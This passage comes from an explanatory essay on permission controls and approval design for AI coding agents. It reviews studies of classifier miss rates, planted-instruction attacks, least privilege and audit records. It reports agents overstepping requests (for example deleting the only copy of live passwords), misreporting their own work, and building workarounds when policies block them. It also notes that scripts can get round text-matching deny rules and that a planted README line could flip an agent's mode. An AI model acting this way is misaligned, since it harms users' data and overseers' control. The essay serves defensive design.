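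These sessions involve real work, which is an advantage over the tester study, but users chose their own permission mode. Some may choose manual approval for riskier projects, which would make manual approval look worse. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode. If they flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 0.72 sessions per 1,000 compared with 0.63. The comparison is encouraging for auto mode, but it doesn't establish that switching to it reduces harm.

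Two outside companies tested deliberate attacks. Anthropic improved the classifier in response to Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after which the classifier's miss rate (the share of dangerous actions it allowed) fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% figure combines attacks that Anthropic had seen with others that it hadn't. Anthropic warns against reading it as the miss rate in ordinary use, where attacks are rarer and less deliberate.

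Trajectory Labs tested agents ten times on each of 72 scenarios with planted instructions. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed, so nearly all of the protection in this test came from the models themselves. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with auto-review, so the extra protections made a larger difference. OpenAI has since released a new version of auto-review.

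None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they covered only 72 scenarios, and repeating a scenario ten times provides less evidence than testing ten different ones. By the rule of thumb for samples with no successes, attempts could still succeed in up to about 4% of similar scenarios. Willison (2026) welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

### Requests that leave the limits unstated

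Independent researchers got much worse results when the agent had to work out what it was allowed to change. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to clean up branches and stored files, cancel jobs and restart services, with no attackers involved. A typical request asked it to cancel old jobs for a range of tickets when similar jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe ones (81.0%).

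This was partly by design, because auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, and 93 of the 253 actions were such edits. Plan mode blocks edits to the project, so the results for the other 160 actions are more relevant to planning. Among those 160, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 requests with newer versions of three products:

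| Product | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three blocked unauthorised actions at a significantly higher rate than authorised ones. The Claude Code figure is especially uncertain because it is based on 24 actions. When the team's classifier judged the same actions twice more, it missed 10 the first time and 16 the second.

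Ji and colleagues say their answer key mechanically applies what each request said. Yang and colleagues disagree, because they found that 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions in their runs broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read from its tools. For instance, a request to delete old files from a range of tickets might not say that it covers only the user's own files. A classifier can hardly enforce a rule it was never given, although it could refuse and ask. I think Yang and colleagues are right that these miss rates reflect incomplete requests at least as much as poor judgement.

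The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete and in which environment. When Claude Code's classifier assessed the same actions again, its miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false blocks from 42% to 2%. The miss rate fell to 20–26% for Codex and 20% for Qwen Code. Using a stronger model as the classifier did not consistently improve the results. When the agents received the limits and restarted the tasks from the beginning, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs.

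This is the most useful result here for a developer, because writing such a sentence takes about a minute. For the shop, a developer might write, "Change only the project copy and the two test databases." The benefit will probably be smaller in practice. Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so they left nothing out, but a developer may forget a database or not know that it exists.

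The team also found that stated limits work better when the approver can see what the agent's earlier commands returned. With this information, the average miss rate across several models in a common test procedure fell from 9% to 2%. For example, a command that cancels a job by number doesn't show who owns the job, but an earlier listing may. Claude Code withholds such output from its classifier to prevent planted instructions from reaching it. Yang and colleagues didn't test planted text in the approver's input, so their result shows how many more misses occur when output is withheld, but not whether the protection justifies them.

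### Why people do better in some studies

In two other experiments, people caught far more than 13.6% of the dangerous actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. The prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had good reason to stay alert.

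In another group, a model first allowed eight harmless actions and passed the participant the other ten, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved those seven actions 46% of the time. This supports the worry that asking a person about flagged actions can undo much of what the model catches. But some of these approvals were reasonable. Of the seven, people most often approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people might want.

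In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged requests from an agent, half of which were unsafe. They approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary short prompt, but only 24.2% when the prompt also showed the user's original restrictions and explained how earlier steps led to the request. With the more detailed prompt, they took a median of 33 seconds instead of 16 and approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests. Most of the improvement came from the extra information, and it is unclear how much the way it was presented helped.

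An extra 17 seconds hardly matters for one decision about a live database, but adding it to every command would slow a long experiment too much. This is another reason to reserve human review for a few important decisions. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The results are easier to compare side by side:

| Study | What made the action dangerous | Approver | Share caught |
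|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A planted command with visible danger | People | 13.6% |
| Anthropic | The same commands | Auto mode | 89.0% |
| Yan | A planted action beyond the task, in plain language | People | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A planted violation, shown in a short prompt | People | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same kind of violation, with its history explained | People | 75.8% |
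| Ji and colleagues | The agent's own choice of the wrong target | Auto mode's classifier | 29.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | The agent's own choice, limits unstated | Auto mode | 33–58% |
| Yang and colleagues | The same actions, limits stated | Auto mode | 92% |

Much of the variation in catch rates comes from how visible the danger is. Auto mode does well when the command itself looks dangerous and badly when the danger depends on an unstated rule or a file it can't see. In tests of CAPER, for example, it prevented little of the harm hidden in project scripts. People have the same difficulty and may not notice it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a controlled 2026 study, 36 participants supervised a coding agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure.

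Results also depend on whether researchers plant the dangerous commands or wait for an agent to produce them. Planted commands allow a fair comparison because every approver gets the same ones, but their designers may make them too obvious. Agents' own mistakes are more realistic and often less obvious. Ji and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own March test, auto mode missed 17% of a set of real cases in which an agent had gone too far. That set could only include cases that somebody had noticed.

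The chance that a dangerous command gets through during a task depends on both the catch rate per command and the number of dangerous commands the agent tries. If a classifier catches 89% of them and its errors are independent, an agent that tries five in one session has a 44% chance of getting at least one through. In practice, an agent may try none, or may repeat the same mistake, in which case the errors may not be independent. Converting a rate per command into a rate per task therefore requires knowing how agents behave.

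The share of blocks that are mistaken depends on how common dangerous commands are. In the same March test, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in real use. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a classifier with these error rates would stop about eight of the ten dangerous commands in every 10,000, along with about 40 harmless ones. Most of its blocks would be mistakes, and during planning each mistake could leave a question unanswered.

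### A test for planning sessions

None of these studies measured approvals during planning, when the agent mainly reads and runs a few experiments but may not edit the project. A better study would have developers plan real changes to their own projects, with the agent working on a copy so that nothing they value is at risk. The researchers would randomly assign each session to one of four arrangements: a person approves commands, a classifier approves them, a classifier decides but refers any command it refuses to a person, or the agent runs freely in a sandbox.

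Each session would contain at most one planted danger among many ordinary commands. In some sessions the danger would be visible in the command itself, and in others it would be hidden in a project script. Further sessions would use a harmless version of the same script to measure how often harmless commands are blocked. Half of the developers would state the agent's limits in advance. An outside group should run the study, or at least choose the commands and publish the results whatever they are.

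Besides counting blocked commands, the researchers should record what each command would have done to the original project, how many assumptions in the plan remained untested, how long the developer spent on approvals, and whether the developer noticed a remaining danger when reading the plan. A few dozen dangerous commands in each group would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in Anthropic's study, but smaller differences would require many more.

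The comparison with the sandbox group would help show whether commands inside a sandbox need approval. If that group's plans left fewer assumptions untested and no more damage would have reached the original project, there would be little reason to require approval inside the sandbox. But if developers in that group more often approved plans with a hidden danger, the approver would have been doing something useful that containment alone does not.

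## Who sets the limits of an experiment, and what record it leaves

A sandbox or a classifier can enforce only the limits that somebody has chosen. In the shop, the developer chose to allow one package registry and two test databases, but no live password. The planning agent has read the code and may be better able to predict what an experiment needs. But the limits exist partly because the agent may be mistaken or hijacked, and if it set them itself, it would use the same faulty judgement.

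### Limits from users, organisations, harnesses and agents

Users often know best which data would be painful to lose, but setting narrow limits is tedious. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that connects to GitHub with a classic access token carrying the broad `repo` permission. The agent gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and it can use them on any repository the user can access, even if the user wanted help with only one project.

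An organisation can set limits that its employees can't loosen. In Claude Code, for example, an administrator can remove auto mode for everyone. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes working out permissions for each task from the worker's role, company policy and the text of the assignment. An agent can't misuse a password that never reaches its system, however capable it is. Working out permissions from the assignment suits planning less well, because nobody can tell from a request to plan a move to version 2 that somebody will need two test databases.

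Strict company policies also make agents less effective and more expensive to run. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 command-line tasks, with and without a policy that allowed access only to listed hosts, made system folders read-only and removed administrator rights. Under the policy, every combination completed fewer tasks, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and cost more per task, by 16% to 167%. Part of the drop in completed tasks came from seven tasks that the policy made impossible.

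The agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. They built workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source, and often ran out of time. Nobody had told them about the limits, so they discovered each one by hitting an error. A planner that is given the limits in advance and can ask for an exception would probably waste less effort, though the study didn't test this.

Harness developers set an experiment's limits for anyone who keeps the defaults, and those limits vary between harnesses. According to the *Run Modes* documentation page for Jan, a coding agent, plan mode blocks every write and every command, so the agent can't run experiments while planning. Jan's default mode runs commands without asking for approval and without a sandbox.

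The agent can also request permissions and leave the decision to someone else. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes PORTICO, a program that checks a coding agent's tool calls against a contract. The contract lists what the agent may use from the start and what it may have on request, and the agent can't add to it. In one example, an agent is changing how a timeout passes from `api.py` to `serialization.py`. It starts with access to `api.py` and can request `serialization.py` because the contract lists it. If the agent requests a plausible-looking note about packaging, the request fails because the note isn't in the contract.

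This would suit the shop. The developer could list the package registry and the test databases, and the harness could grant access to them when the agent needs it. Any other request would go to the developer.

A request may still include more permissions than the task requires. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a plan can need every permission in it while a different plan for the same task needs fewer. A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined Google's and Microsoft's published permission tables and found more than one smallest set for 3.2% of the Google tasks and roughly 30% to 33% of those for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's cloud services.

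The shop's agent could count the unreadable dates with read access to the live orders or with write access to a copy. Neither permission includes the other, and the developer may strongly prefer to grant one over the other, so the agent should mention the alternative when it asks for one. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval prompts that show both the consequence of an action and a less intrusive way to get the same result.

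### Why an agent must not widen its own permissions

Grida's specification lets an agent propose leaving plan mode but not leave it on its own, and the same rule applies to the scope of an experiment. The harness tracks the current mode and reports it to the agent. Only a human can authorise a change, either by pressing a button or by typing something like "looks good, go". If the model could change the mode itself, a line planted in a README might be enough to make it do so.

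Claude Code has several protections of this kind. As Anthropic described them in September 2026:

- Deny rules hold in every mode, including the one that bypasses permission checks.
- Asking the agent in conversation to change the permission mode has no effect.
- A project's own settings files can't start a session in auto mode or with checks bypassed, so copying a stranger's project doesn't loosen the limits.
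- No mode automatically approves writes to certain protected files, except when the user has made bypassing available and is either bypassing checks or planning.
- By default, the classifier blocks the agent from typing into Claude Code's own terminal window and from launching another agent with its safety checks off.

Jan never lets the agent change its own permission files, and a session that starts with approval prompts keeps them until it ends.

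An agent that can run scripts can get around these protections, because a deny rule that matches the text of a command doesn't block a script that has the same effect. The operating system can stop the script if the sandbox keeps the settings folders read-only, as Codex's does.

### How well agents judge what they may do

Outside control would matter less if agents were good at choosing narrow limits. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*. For each of 120 terminal tasks, a model read the request, looked at the environment and listed the files an agent should be able to read, write or execute. The researchers then checked whether the task still worked under those permissions and whether an attack succeeded.

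Leading models often left out permissions that a task needed and granted access that it didn't. Telling them to be stricter wouldn't fix both errors. More reasoning didn't help either, since each model only became more consistent in its own kind of mistake. It worked better to have the model first go through the task step by step, listing everything it would need, and then check each entry. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and it reduced successful attacks for every model. A harness could use this method to draft a set of permissions for a person to approve.

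Agents also guess when a request is vague. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worded 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, in 32 ways each. Five combinations of model and harness attempted them with approval prompts off. In the runs where agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went too far 55.8% to 67.8% of the time. Because they often took no action, these errors occurred in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs.

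How precisely the request identified its target mattered most. Of the runs in which agents acted, 67.9% were correct and within bounds when the request named the exact object, compared with 8.6% when several objects fitted the description. Agents were almost as likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when there were none (65.5%).

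The study used models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which were not the strongest available in 2026, so its exact rates may not apply to newer models. The weakness still matters for planning, because a developer who asks for a migration plan may not say which database the experiment should use. Giving the agent an obvious way to ask may help. The same small OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode, and the researchers suspect the difference arises because Codex makes asking easier.

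Agents sometimes do more than the user asked, even on clear and harmless tasks. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 7,500 trials over 500 such scenarios, also run without approval checks. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder, and the agent deletes `.env.old`, the only copy of the live passwords.

They also tested whether stating the limits helps, using a separate set of 76 scenarios. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 3.9% of runs when told what it was allowed to do, and in 15.8% when not told. With another model, GLM-4.6, the difference was 17.1 percentage points on this set but only 2.6 on a more varied one, so the 76 scenarios were probably unusually sensitive to wording.

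The harness made a larger difference. On the full set, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs with OpenHands, which stops and asks before continuing, and in 27.7% of runs with Claude Code. These rates may be somewhat too high, because about a quarter of the flagged runs in a hand-checked sample were false alarms.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38.33% of these episodes, gone beyond the request in 10.20%, and misreported its own work in 22.58%. Some episodes could fall into more than one group. These percentages are shares of the complaints, not of all sessions, and the study couldn't count mistakes that developers never mentioned.

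About 90% of the episodes led only to extra effort or lost trust, and just 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. But in 91.49% of the logged cases where the problem was solved, the agent solved it only after the developer objected. The low rate of lasting damage may therefore depend on somebody watching, and a subagent that experiments in the background is watched less closely.

Agents can learn to limit the access they use, at least on simple tasks. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that a trained model behaved safely in all 1,020 runs on kinds of task absent from its training. Before training, the model behaved safely in 689 runs, though it had the same instruction to use as little access as possible. The perfect score is limited evidence because the researchers chose the best of three training runs and concluded that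 they needed harder tasks.

Better tools can also help. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports up to 52% less misbehaviour after its developers added permission rules and purpose-built tools. These improvements make agents more useful as advisers on scope, but they don't justify letting agents set it, because even a well-trained agent can follow a planted instruction.

### What official guidance asks for

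The most directly applicable official guidance is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. Its current revision dates from 2020, before coding agents. It requires organisations to give users, and programs acting for them, only the access their tasks need. A coding agent is such a program. Under the catalogue's logging rules, audit records must include the type of event, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and the identities involved. Federal agencies have to select controls from the catalogue according to risk, while most companies can choose whether to follow it. Davidovich and colleagues based their strict policy on the catalogue.

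*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) specifically addresses agents, but it is an agreement among researchers, not a law or a standard. It advises developers to tie permissions to the current task instead of giving the agent a permanent set. It recommends that organisations deploying agents require fresh authorisation for anything outside that scope, and that cloud platforms provide isolated environments. It also recommends checks that reveal attempts to gain more access, so a record that lists only successful commands would not be enough.

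### What the person approving a plan should see

The harness should keep the record of an experiment, because agents misreport their own work often enough to matter. It has to record more than shell commands, because the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files don't go through the shell. Qu and colleagues therefore logged both shell commands and the agent's tool calls. They also recorded the files before and after each run, so they could apply new checks later without rerunning the agent.

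A developer who has to decide on a plan won't read all of that. For the shop, a short summary with the full log attached might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for the shop |
|---|---|
| Commands | `make test` with versions 1 and 2; `migrate.py` on a full copy |
| Scope | Could write to the project copy and two test databases; could contact one package registry during installation; had no live password |
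| Refused requests | Connection to the payment provider, 14 attempts |
| Results | 312 unreadable dates; two tests fail with both versions |
| Leftovers | One worktree and its branch; two test databases; no saved permission rules |

The scope shows the developer how much could have gone wrong, even if nothing did. It also helps the developer interpret the results. For example, a report of no connection to the live database is more reassuring if the sandbox blocked that connection than if the agent didn't try it.

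Refused requests can show that evidence is missing or that an agent was looking for a way around its limits. In the shop, the refusals explain why two tests failed. The harness should group them, because agents tend to repeat the same requests. Under the strict policy in *Permission Denied*, about a third of runs hit at least one block, and runs that hit a network block recorded 10.5 network blocks on average. If the record listed fourteen refusals for the payment provider on separate lines, a reader could easily miss a single attempt to reach the live database.

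Claude Code keeps a list of recently denied actions, which the user can retry with manual approval. The list leaves out actions that Claude Code refused because the classifier returned no verdict. By default, the classifier stops the agent from writing to the session's saved history, which protects the record of what the agent did. A harness that runs experiments would do better to store its log outside the sandbox, where neither the agent nor a hostile package can alter it.

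An experiment can leave behind permissions as well as files. For example, a "don't ask again" rule set during the experiment may still apply to the real project.

### Why plan approval should not carry over permissions

Inside the experiment, the agent could delete any order and rewrite any file because they were all copies. If those permissions carried over when the developer approved the plan, the agent could do the same to the originals, even though the developer had agreed only to a list of changes.

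In Claude Code, approving a plan also switches the session to another permission mode, named in the approval option. If the session started with permission bypassing enabled, one option approves the plan and turns off further prompts for the rest of the session. This appears in capitals in the label, but a developer thinking about 312 unreadable dates could easily miss it. Two separate questions would be safer, one about the plan and one about what the agent may do while carrying it out.

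*Lingering Authority* describes the general problem as permission that outlasts the subtask that justified it. PORTICO removes a temporary permission when the subtask ends. In the shop, the harness would cancel access to the package registry and the test databases when the experiment ends, then set a new scope from the approved plan. That scope might allow edits to the files the plan names but require the developer's separate consent for the live migration.

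Approvals can also go out of date. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the product actually did. In the other five, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking authorisation at the moment an action takes effect.

The shop's plan could go out of date in the same way. If the developer approves it on Monday and the migration runs on Thursday, new orders will have arrived and someone may have edited `migrate.py`. Before the live run, the harness should check that the script is the one the agent tested and that the number of unreadable dates is still 312. If either has changed, the developer should have to approve the migration again.

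### Consent to one experiment, a class of experiments, or only the plan

Having the agent ask before each experiment gives the developer the most control. An experiment can cost money or expose private data before a plan exists, and rejecting the plan afterwards doesn't undo either. One experiment may involve thirty commands, but the developer could approve the shop's specification once, including its data, network access and time limits, instead of approving each command.

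The main objection is that planning stops whenever the agent has a new question and the developer is away. Frequent questions also lead to approval fatigue, and *Access Control for Agentic AI* says designers should measure the burden of interruptions because tired approvers are a security risk.

Others would ask the developer to approve only the plan. If an experiment uses invented data in a disposable sandbox, there is little to approve, and the developer can concentrate on the plan. This argument is good for a test suite that needs no secrets or network access. It is weaker when the copied orders contain real customers' data, since test output can reach the company that runs the model. It also assumes that someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

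Consent to a class of experiments lies between the two. For the shop, the developer might write, "Until Friday, you may run tests and migration scripts on copies of the orders with invented customer details. You may contact the package registry during installation and nothing else. Stop after two hours of machine time." The agent can then try a second repair for the unreadable dates without asking, and the harness can turn these limits into settings.

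Such consent needs a firm upper limit. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a ceiling that a person sets when granting permission. An agent with a good record can earn more freedom below the ceiling but cannot raise it. If the agent fakes that record, it gains only access that the person had already accepted as the worst case. The paper also suggests dropping permissions that the agent hasn't used for a while or since the last phase of work.

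The wording of the developer's consent may cover something they didn't foresee. If a colleague later replaced the invented customers in the saved file with real ones, the consent would still appear to apply. An expiry date limits this problem, and the harness can withdraw consent automatically if the file changes.

For most sandboxed experiments, consent to a whole class of experiments seems the best default, because the developer makes one careful decision and the planner can keep working. Separate consent makes sense when an experiment needs real personal data, spends significant money or has to reach a system outside the sandbox. For example, the developer should decide separately whether the shop's agent may test the new date format against the real payment provider.
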